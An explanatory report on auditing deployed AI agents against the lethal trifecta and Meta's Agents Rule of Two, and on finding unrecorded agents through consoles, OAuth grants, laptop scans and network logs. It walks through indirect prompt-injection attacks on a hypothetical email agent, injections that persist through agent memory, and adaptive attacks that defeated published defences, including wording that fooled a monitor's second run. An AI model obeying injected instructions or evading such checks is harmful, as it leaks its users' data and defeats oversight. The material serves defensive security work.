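# Auditing deployed AI agents for the combination of untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action

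## What design rules are agents checked against?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user or an organisation by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. Many agents read text that strangers wrote, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can act on the outside world. A stranger can turn such an agent against its owner by hiding instructions in the text. Two published design rules forbid or restrict this combination: the lethal trifecta, which the software developer Simon Willison named in June 2025, and the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published that October. An auditor checks each running agent's capabilities against one of these rules, and the result depends a good deal on which rule the auditor picks and how the auditor reads it.

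### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types the malicious text into the system, while in indirect injection, the agent picks it up from a web page, a document or a tool's output as it works. The design rules mainly address indirect injection because its victim is the agent's own user.

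Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched all reach the model as a single sequence of text. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form field. Both attacks depend on software that mixes trusted and untrusted text.

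Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates the attack with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. The attack runs as follows:

1. An attacker sends the user a spam email. It contains an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker.
2. Email-Bot fetches the unread mail in order to summarise it. The text of the spam email enters the context window, the stretch of text the model works from, next to the user's request.
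3. The model treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction and calls the tool that reads the inbox.
4. The model then calls a tool named Send-New-Email, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the private messages as the body.

The attacker doesn't need a password, because the user has already granted every permission the attack relies on. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying autonomous agents, calls this an authorization bypass.

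### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison published the lethal trifecta on 16 June 2025 as a warning to people who connect tools to language models. It has these parts:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- any means of external communication that "could be used to steal your data".

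An agent that combines untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action is open to data theft, and Willison advises avoiding this trifecta entirely. Outward action includes more than sending email. Any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, since an attacker can have the agent put the stolen text into the address it requests. Data can also leak when the agent loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. One supplier's tool may read private files while another's fetches web pages.

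Meta published its rule on 31 October 2025, drawing on Willison's post and a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. The Chromium guideline lets a programmer combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three. Meta applies the same limit to agents. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must satisfy "no more than two of the following three properties within a session".

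- **Untrusted input (A):** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- **Sensitive access (B):** the agent "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **Outward action (C):** the agent "can change state or communicate externally".

A session is one run of the agent with a continuous context window, and a new session starts with a fresh one. If a task needs A, B and C in the same session, the agent is not allowed to run autonomously and needs supervision, which Meta defines as human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Supervision usually takes the form of an approval gate, where an action waits for a person or another reliable check.

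The biggest difference from the trifecta is the phrase "change state". A test scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left the mailbox. An assistant that cannot send anything out would pass Willison's test despite being open to this attack, but it would fail Meta's because marking a message as read changes state.

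Willison tells users to avoid the combination and makes no exception for supervised agents. Meta's rule allows an agent to hold A, B and C together if someone checks its actions, or at different times if a fresh session separates them. An auditor applying Meta's rule therefore needs to know about the agent's sessions and approvals as well as its tools.

For Email-Bot, Meta lists a remedy for each property. The developer can restrict A by having the agent process mail only from trustworthy senders, which keeps the spam out of the context window and leaves a BC configuration. The developer can restrict B by running the agent without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which leaves AC. The developer can restrict C by letting the agent send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In that AB configuration, the injection may still influence the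 agent, but the attacker cannot complete the attack.

### Three example agents

Meta applies the rule to three more hypothetical agents. In each, the developer keeps some of the restricted property and puts controls around it, so auditing these agents is harder than counting whether they have no more than two of the three properties.

The public travel assistant searches the web for information about destinations (A) and uses the customer's private details to make bookings (B), so its designers restrict its outward actions (C). A person confirms every action, such as a reservation or a deposit. The assistant may also open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never one it constructed itself. This prevents it from writing a customer's details into a web address and sending them out with the request.

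The research assistant works in a browser. It fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses (C), and it has to read the results to plan its next move (A). Its designers restrict its sensitive access (B). They run the browser in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without preloaded session data, so the agent is not already logged in to the user's accounts. They also give the agent little private information beyond the user's initial prompt, and they tell the user how the agent might share what it gets. A user can still expose a secret by typing it into that prompt.

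The internal coder writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It needs to access some production systems (B) and change them (C), and its developers want few human interruptions because it works at high volume. The designers therefore restrict untrusted input (A). They filter every data source by who wrote the material (author lineage), and people review items the filter has wrongly blocked. This may be the hardest of the designs to sustain. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025), judges that keeping untrusted content away from a coding tool is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of the model. He thinks the ways of sending data out are generally the easiest part to remove.

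Meta also lets an agent move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, the agent starts with A and C and browses the internet. It then makes a one-way switch to B, with the system disabling communication before the agent accesses internal systems. The context window may already hold an attacker's text, which may steer the agent towards private data, but the agent can no longer send that data out. Meta does not list the other safe transitions and tells readers to work them out from the attack path, which runs from A through B to C.

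The order matters, and the switch must be one-way. If the system restored communication later in the same session, the context window would hold both untrusted text and private data while the agent could communicate. Meta's example covers only communication, but by the rule's definition of C, the agent must also lose the ability to change the internal systems it now reaches. Otherwise, injected text could make it alter or delete records there. An auditor has to confirm that software outside the model enforces the switch, because an instruction in the prompt would leave the decision to the model, which the attacker is trying to control.

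### Why the rules limit the design

A firm could leave its agents as they are and buy a filter that detects injections, which several vendors sell. Willison objects that such products typically claim to catch something like 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. Elsewhere he calls 99% a failing grade. He reasons that attackers choose which attacks to send. A component that fails at random once in a hundred times may be good engineering, but an attacker will look for an attack that gets through and then use it repeatedly.

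Design limits do not depend on recognising an attack. If an agent has no tool that can send data out, a spam email cannot make it do so, however the email is worded. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) bases an architecture on this idea, treating the language model as an untrusted component that only proposes actions, while a small body of ordinary software decides which ones go ahead. CaMeL, a design pattern that tracks where each piece of data came from, follows similar reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, whose brief draws on discussions with security experts in and around the companies that build the models, concludes that agent security "should not rely on detection alone". It still recommends detectors as a complement, because strict limits by themselves may make agents too much less useful.

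The best evidence against relying on detection comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences they were testing. In their search-based method, a language model proposes variations on an injection, the program scores each one against the defended system, and the best go into the next round. They also used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes, and gradient methods, which use the target model's internal calculations. Finally, they ran an online competition with more than 500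 human participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording marks trusted text, repeats the user's task or forbids harmful behaviour | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
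| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know | Data Sentinel: over 80%. MELON: 76%, or 95% against an attacker who knows the method |

Some of the successful attacks were simple. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task, and the winning injection presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the request. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The attackers added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the other instructions, so the second run did not repeat the malicious tool calls. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search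 succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These percentages measure whether a determined attacker can break a defence, not how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, the detector's confidence score, which someone who emails a stranger's assistant would rarely see. They grant that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. They also warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because each test followed the original paper's set-up. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Auditors can use the finding more narrowly, as a reason to treat a vendor's near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks as weak evidence that an agent is safe.

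### Newer tests of current models

Meta says its rule applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Models have improved considerably since October 2025.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition at the security firm Gray Swan, together with several large developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as successful only if it triggered the harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to provoke, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

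Attempts take little effort, and at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts if each were independent. In the competition, the number of successes per model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The most recent figures from a large developer are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). On a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its competitors' products, though an outside firm built the benchmark.

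The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a stronger result from the same document. In 129 test scenarios with browser agents in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that the condition in Meta's rule might one day hold, but it doesn't show that it holds now. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual rule of thumb, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. On the other benchmark, attacks succeeded against the same model in 2.0% of cases.

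Results also vary with the setting. In Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. An organisation that runs the model behind a different interface, with its own choice of tools, cannot assume that the most favourable figure applies, and it often has few published results to consult. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about their spring 2026 models. Anthropic gave results for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, using known attacks, and Google published no injection results.

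Outside researchers have also found that persistent attacks succeed more often than stock ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a method for training small models to resist prompt injection, developed by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. Off-the-shelf injections worked on the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks the team had chosen because they were vulnerable. Under one attack, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the filter discards any document it flags, along with the data the agent needed.

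The security vendor PromptArmor goes further in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around business workflows, and claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI risk assessments, so it benefits from that result. The other published tests support keeping the design rules even without it. Attacks on the best models now fail far more often than they did in 2025, which reduces the harm from an agent that breaks the rules. But a persistent attacker still succeeds often enough to matter when the agent has access to something valuable.

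### Objections and limits

Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harm other than data theft. But Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change state (C) may do damage without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

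Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. He said an agent without B may write to and communicate freely with only those systems whose compromise would not seriously harm the user, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Under this reply the rule still holds, but applying it depends on how B is defined. Consider an agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a company's official account. It holds no private data, so an auditor reading the rule quickly would find only A and C and pass it. Yet an attacker who hijacks the agent can publish anything in the company's name. If Ayzenberg's reading is right, the account is a sensitive system, and the agent has all three properties. Auditors who equate B with confidential data will miss such agents.

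Meta also says the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, attackers who use agents to produce spam, or milder results of injection such as false information in an answer. Meta still asks developers to limit each agent to the access it needs. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that oversight may be illusory when people click through approval requests. The rule also suits some useful agents poorly, especially background processes in which a human check would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes that other AI systems can eventually supervise these agents.

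### Which three properties count

Writers use the same names for different rules. The Frontier Model Forum describes the ban on combining all three properties, but states it with Willison's list, in which the last item is external communication. In *ASTELD* the lethal trifecta appears as a finding of Microsoft's about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device, and the last item has become the ability to "communicate with and act upon external services". That wording is close to Meta's C under Willison's name. The choice decides which agents pass:

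| Agent | Willison's trifecta | Rule of Two, with B as private data only | Rule of Two, with B as any sensitive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot as first designed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Mail sorter that reads all incoming mail and can mark or delete it, but has no way to send data out | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Agent that reads public comments and posts from the company's account, with no private data | Passes | Passes | Fails |

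Meta's wording also leaves unclear whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, a question a security commentator raises in mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). This matters for agents whose memory lasts between sessions. As *ASTELD* describes for OpenClaw, an injected instruction can make the agent edit its own memory files, so the attacker's text survives a restart. The agent then loads that text into the next session's fresh context window. An agent that browses the web on Monday and handles payroll on Tuesday would satisfy a rule that counts properties per session, even though Monday's injection could act on Tuesday. Unless something reliable checks the memory between sessions, the auditor should count it as untrusted input.

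Before counting violations, an auditor therefore has to write down whether C includes changes of state, whether B extends to systems that hold no secrets, and how to treat memory. Otherwise, two auditors can count different numbers of violations in the same agents without either making a mistake. Meta's version with the broad reading of B is the safer default because it flags every agent in the table, but it also flags more agents overall, and each of those needs a redesign, an approval gate or a recorded decision to accept the risk.

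## How does an organisation find out which agents it is running?

An auditor can apply a design rule only to known agents, so an audit starts with the inventory, the organisation's record of its agents and their owners, tools, credentials and data. Inventories are often incomplete because employees can build or install agents without asking anyone. To find shadow agents, which run without the organisation's approval or knowledge, organisations search agent platforms, identity records, employees' machines and network logs.

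### What counts as one agent

"Agent" has no settled definition. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment. This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines, but not a chat program without tools or an MCP server with no model attached. Other counts include every AI model, assistant or automated workflow.

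The count also depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose 200 employees each run the same coding agent on their own laptop. A software catalogue would list one product. Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security software for company machines, would count 200 agents, because its documentation defines an agent as "a combination of a user, a device, and an agent type" (quoted by Canale and Soulis). An auditor can't tell from either number how many verdicts to reach. If 50 of the employees have added a tool that sends messages, their agents may break a rule that the other 150 satisfy.

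The most useful unit for this kind of audit is the combination of model, instructions, tools, credentials and owner, because a change in any of them can change the verdict or who is responsible for acting on it. An agent that reads mail can reach much less with an intern's credentials than with a finance director's. Auditors can still review many agents at once if the agents have matching tools and their credentials reach the same systems.

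Agents that call other agents complicate the count further. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain that October. It found that 97% ran agents that call other agents, and 40% connected to agents belonging to other organisations. One agent might read web pages and pass a summary to another that can reach the payroll system and send messages. Each agent looks acceptable by itself, but the summary can carry an attacker's text from a web page to the second agent. The inventory therefore has to record which agents can pass text to each other.

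### What an inventory record contains

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* lists three questions an organisation must be able to answer: where its agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. An audit against the trifecta or the Rule of Two needs more detail:

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Someone has to answer questions, make changes and retire the agent |
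| Platform or machine it runs on | Shows where to confirm that the agent still exists |
| Model and instructions, with versions | Reveals changes since the last check |
| Every source of text, and who can write to it | Untrusted input (A) |
| Tools and MCP servers, and where their settings are stored | Sensitive access (B) and outward action (C) |
| Credentials: whose account, which permissions, how to revoke them | How far B and C extend |
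| Session limits, and any memory kept between sessions | Whether an attacker's text can outlast a session |
| Approval gates and other controls outside the model | Whether an agent with A, B and C has supervision |
| Other agents it calls or receives text from | Combinations that single records hide |
| How and when the organisation found it, and when it last ran | How complete and current the inventory is |

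Organisations can easily overlook the sources of the text an agent reads. Gravitee's accountability framework covers each agent's identity, sponsor, role, authority, oversight and recourse. Those headings, like Okta's questions, concern access and responsibility, so an organisation could address them all without recording that strangers can write to a mailbox the agent reads. It needs a record of these sources before it can label each tool as A, B or C.

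Agents that are no longer in use also belong in the inventory until someone has revoked their credentials. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security vendor, and found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and many had left working credentials behind (Global Security Mag, *New Cequence & EMA Research*).

### Where different agents show up

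No single source covers every kind of agent. This table shows what an organisation would typically find for four examples:

| Agent | Platform console | Identity and OAuth records | Scan of the laptop | Network logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent built inside a customer database, using its creator's credentials | The agent and its settings | At most a permission in the creator's name | Nothing | Nothing, if data moves directly between cloud services |
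| Well-known coding agent on a laptop | Usually nothing | Any account it has permission to use | The product, and some of its settings | A connection to the model provider |
| Home-made script that calls a model | Nothing | Usually nothing | Something only if it is running and the scanner recognises the model service | A connection, if the laptop's traffic passes through the company |
| Agent that uses a model stored on the laptop | Nothing | Usually nothing | The local model, if the scanner recognises it | No connection to a model |

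### Platform consoles and registries

An agent platform, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce Agentforce, is a service on which customers build and run agents. Its administration console is a good place to start because the platform already stores each agent's settings. But most platforms list only the agents built on them, according to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*. A company that uses several platforms has to combine their lists.

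Some vendors sell registries that find and list an organisation's agents. Dataiku's Agent Management connects to AWS Bedrock, Databricks, Google Vertex, Copilot Studio, Azure Foundry, Agentforce, Snowflake Cortex and Dataiku's own platform. It also accepts data from custom-built agents through OpenTelemetry, a common format for software activity records. It scans these sources, lists the agents in one inventory and identifies the tools and models each agent uses, which would fill several fields in the record above.

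Dataiku presents the product as finding every agent a company runs, whichever platform it was built on. A registry can do that only if it connects to every platform in use. Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks companies' use of AI tools, commonly found agents in Atlassian's Rovo Agents, Zapier Agents, Claude Managed Agents, Cursor Automations and ChatGPT Agents. None of these is among the connections listed for Dataiku's launch, though that list may be incomplete. Before relying on a registry, an auditor should compare its connections with the platforms employees use.

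### Identity records and inherited credentials

An organisation's identity provider is the system that manages accounts and controls what each account can log in to. If every agent had its own account, the provider's records would be close to a complete list of the organisation's agents. But in Gravitee's survey, only 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity.

The best evidence from other organisations is the usage data that Nudge Security's software collects automatically in customers' systems. Nudge published the results in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, the median organisation with at least one agent had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two.

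Some platforms give an agent its own account, but many agents work through the credentials of the employee who created them. The agent may use that employee's API key, a secret code that lets software into a service, or an OAuth grant, which an employee creates by clicking "allow" when an application asks to use their account. An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can then reach whatever the manager can.

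Agents that inherit an employee's credentials are harder to audit. The identity provider has no new account to list, so it may not show that the agent exists. Activity logs also attribute the agent's actions to the employee. If a sales manager's agent exports customer records overnight, an investigator cannot easily tell from the log whether the manager or the agent did it. Nudge adds that the agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles.

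An administrator can look for possible agents by listing OAuth grants, which show the applications employees have connected and what each may read or change. Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67%, most often connected to Google Workspace. A grant does not show whether the application is an agent or a simpler tool, so someone has to ask the employee.

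Old grants matter too, because they remain valid until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies.

Nudge observed these agents directly rather than relying on executives' estimates. But its figures cover only its own customers, who may differ from other companies, and Help Net Security does not report how many there were. The median of seven leaves out organisations where Nudge found no agents, and the true figure for the rest may be higher because its software may have missed some.

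### Scans of employees' machines

Most agents on laptops don't appear in platform consoles. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. Some of those servers were missing from the central inventory.

Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint finds agents running on a device by observing their processes, and the Microsoft 365 admin centre reports them as shadow AI. This reporting is in public preview and requires managed devices. The documentation that Canale and Soulis cite lists the products by name, including ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Ollama and OpenCode. A script that an employee wrote has no product name, so it is not on the list.

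Canale and Soulis tried to close this gap with Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows. They began with a taxonomy of nine kinds of agent software:

- command-line coding agents;
- desktop agents;
- code editors built around AI;
- agents and assistants that run inside other code editors;
- programs that run models locally;
- agentic browsers and browser extensions;
- frameworks for building agents;
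- home-made agents;
- supporting software such as MCP servers.

They also distinguished six layers of evidence: the software's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history. On the test machine, the coding agent Claude Code left traces in all six. A home-made Python agent left traces in only two, because the scanner could observe only a shell (the program through which software runs commands) and a connection to a model provider.

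#### Why behaviour is not enough

A scanner that flags any program that connects to the internet and runs commands would also flag ordinary developer tools. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with "behavioural twins", two copies of a script that behave identically but connect to different services. One connects to a language model and the other to, for example, a public library of software packages. A rule based only on behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

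Agent Detector checks both what a program does and which AI service it uses. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services. It flags a probable agent when a program communicates with a model and has started a shell. It identifies the service from internet addresses that a provider has reserved for its models, or from the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of which names belong to which addresses. Agent Detector is designed to run every hour and does not read prompts or file contents. If it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

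#### What the test found

The test used 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one laptop and counted the majority result. These are the results with a standard user's permissions:

| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
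| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The name-based method found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a named product. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged no harmless workload. A scan took about 0.15 seconds.

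The perfect score overstates how well the detector would work in a company. Canale and Soulis built both the detector and the test, and they corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share found is 74% to 100%. The scans also took place within seconds of each agent starting, when it is easiest to identify.

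In a further experiment, an agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. Scans at 40 random moments found it 15 times. If such an agent worked all day and hourly scans were independent, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. Agents that keep a single connection open can be harder to find. For four providers without reserved addresses, the DNS record expired within five minutes, and the detector could then no longer identify the connection. For OpenAI, this took less than a minute. An hourly scan will usually miss these agents.

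#### What the scan misses

The detector missed three agents: one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows. Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave nothing on the laptop to find. Software that records new processes and connections continuously could catch the five-second agent, though it would produce much more data and would not cover configuration files.

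Scans can also miss tools that are configured inside project folders. Many coding agents read a list of MCP servers from a file in the project they are working on, such as .mcp.json. The version of Agent Detector in the study reads only the settings in the user's profile, so it can find the agent but miss the tool that lets the agent send data out. The same agent on the same laptop may also have different tools in different projects, so an auditor has to search the project folders before filling in the tools field.

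Scanning employees' machines is a form of workplace monitoring, even when the scanner collects only tool names. Canale and Soulis advise organisations under European data protection law to assume they need a formal impact assessment. In France, firms with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before scanning. Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a pilot group and keeping the scanner's notices turned off, so that the organisation can measure false alarms before interrupting anyone.

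### Network and gateway logs

Many companies pass their web traffic through a proxy that records which services employees contact. Security software compares these records with a catalogue of known applications. Microsoft's version, Defender for Cloud Apps, lists more than 31,000 applications. According to its documentation, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, it "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog".

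Even when the service is in the catalogue, the log shows only that a machine connected to it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that use the same model provider look the same. The company also cannot see traffic from laptops that connect from elsewhere, unless they have software that forwards it. Agents using local models make no connection to a provider, and encryption increasingly hides the names of the services that other agents contact.

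Researchers can identify some agents from the size and timing of encrypted messages. AgentPrint, a method that Canale and Soulis cite, scored 0.866 on a measure that combines missed agents with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It requires trained models and a place to capture the traffic, and it does not reveal which program or user was responsible.

A gateway is a server through which a company routes its agents' requests to models. Its logs can be more detailed, but they cover only the agents that use it. The OAuth connections Nudge observed bypass the gateway and the company network because the data travels directly from one cloud service to another. Network logs are therefore most useful for finding machines and services to investigate further.

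### Why surveys of inventories disagree

Surveys differ widely on how many organisations appear to have a complete inventory of their agents. In a survey by Guild.ai, a vendor of agent software, 96.4% of respondents were confident that they had a complete inventory, but only 35.9% required agents to be registered. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 60.5% were confident without requiring registration, though they might have had another way of finding agents. The figures show a gap between confidence and one control, but without the sample and the exact questions, they cannot establish how many inventories were complete.

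IBM's much lower figure comes from *AI in motion* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, conducted with the Dubai Future Foundation in late 2025 and early 2026. *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, from the security vendor Akto, gives a similar result for agents and their MCP connections. The EMA survey for Cequence asked about excessive access, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a gap there similar to Guild.ai's.

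| Survey | What the percentage describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guild.ai | Confident of a complete inventory | 96.4% |
| Guild.ai | Require registration | 35.9% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Organisations that maintain an inventory of their AI | 18% |
| Akto | Organisations with a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of agents and MCP connections | 21% |
| EMA for Cequence | Leaders confident that their agents have no more access than they need | 94% |
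| EMA for Cequence | Leaders whose organisations had done the work to ensure it | 33% |
| Gravitee | Agents that are monitored and secured | 57% |

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the questions. A person can feel confident without having checked, but an honest respondent may hesitate to claim a standard as high as "fully maintained". IBM also asked about AI in general, which is harder to list than agents alone. Its report describes the 18% once as organisations with a "complete" inventory and once as those with a "current" one. Help Net Security combined the two and wrote that fewer than one in five had a complete, current inventory. This is stricter than either of IBM's descriptions, because a complete list can be out of date and a current one can have gaps.

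Two surveys of the same companies could also disagree because they reached different people. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey by Veeam, a data-management vendor, in which chief executives were far more confident than their security and information chiefs that the company had a complete picture of its AI systems. IBM's sample included heads of AI, technology, security, risk and legal departments, who are closer to the problem than most chief executives.

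All these sponsors sell products for managing or securing AI, so each has an interest in showing that companies lack control. That interest could equally favour a low inventory figure or a high confidence figure placed next to a low figure for practice. It alone cannot explain the gap between 96.4% and 18%.

The 57% in Gravitee's November announcement comes from respondents' estimates of the share of their agents that were monitored and secured. The announcement contains no inventory figure. Respondents could include only the agents they knew about, so the 57% probably leaves out shadow agents and looks better as a result. The same problem affects an earlier survey of 750 technology leaders, from which Gravitee (2026) estimated that large American and British firms had deployed 3 million agents. It reported that 47% were unmonitored and put the number at risk at 1.5 million, although 47%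 of 3 million is 1.4 million.

In Gravitee's October survey, 16% of organisations reported more than 150 agents, while Nudge found a median of seven. The results may differ so much because Gravitee asked leaders in six sectors for their own counts, while Nudge counted the agents its software detected among its customers. Neither is a reliable estimate for companies in general.

Other surveys suggest that agents are often in use before anyone records them. IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry* reports that 45% of respondents to a survey by the software company Optro knew or suspected that deployment often happened without formal approval or review. In a study of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that 70% thought teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. Both results reflect executives' impressions, and IBM's result covers technology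 in general, not agents specifically.

### Measuring whether the inventory is complete

An organisation can test its inventory by searching a random sample of machines, platforms and OAuth grants, listing the agents it finds, and checking how many were already on record. If a search finds 80 agents and the inventory contains 30 of them, the inventory covered 38% of the agents found. This figure excludes agents that the search cannot detect. The organisation should calculate it separately for laptops and cloud platforms, because a good result for one may hide a poor result for the other.

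Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers that made a similar comparison and found that security teams saw roughly a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor sells discovery software, and its customers may have had unusually poor records, so other organisations should measure their own share.

Even an accurate inventory can go out of date quickly, since agents can create scripts, MCP servers and further agents. Canale and Soulis describe the growth of unapproved items with a simple model:

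X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

X is the number of unapproved items in a given month, and A is the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates ρ new items a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the existing items. A share φ of the existing items can act as agents and create σ more items each. If σφ is larger than δ, X grows exponentially.

In their illustrative example, σφ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5. Retiring 5% of items a month lets the existing stock grow by 5% a month, even before employees add anything. Retiring 15% makes the total level off at ten items per employee. An organisation can deliberately retire only what it has found, so better discovery makes a higher δ possible. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model cannot predict how fast any real organisation's inventory will go out of date.

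## How is each agent's access classified?

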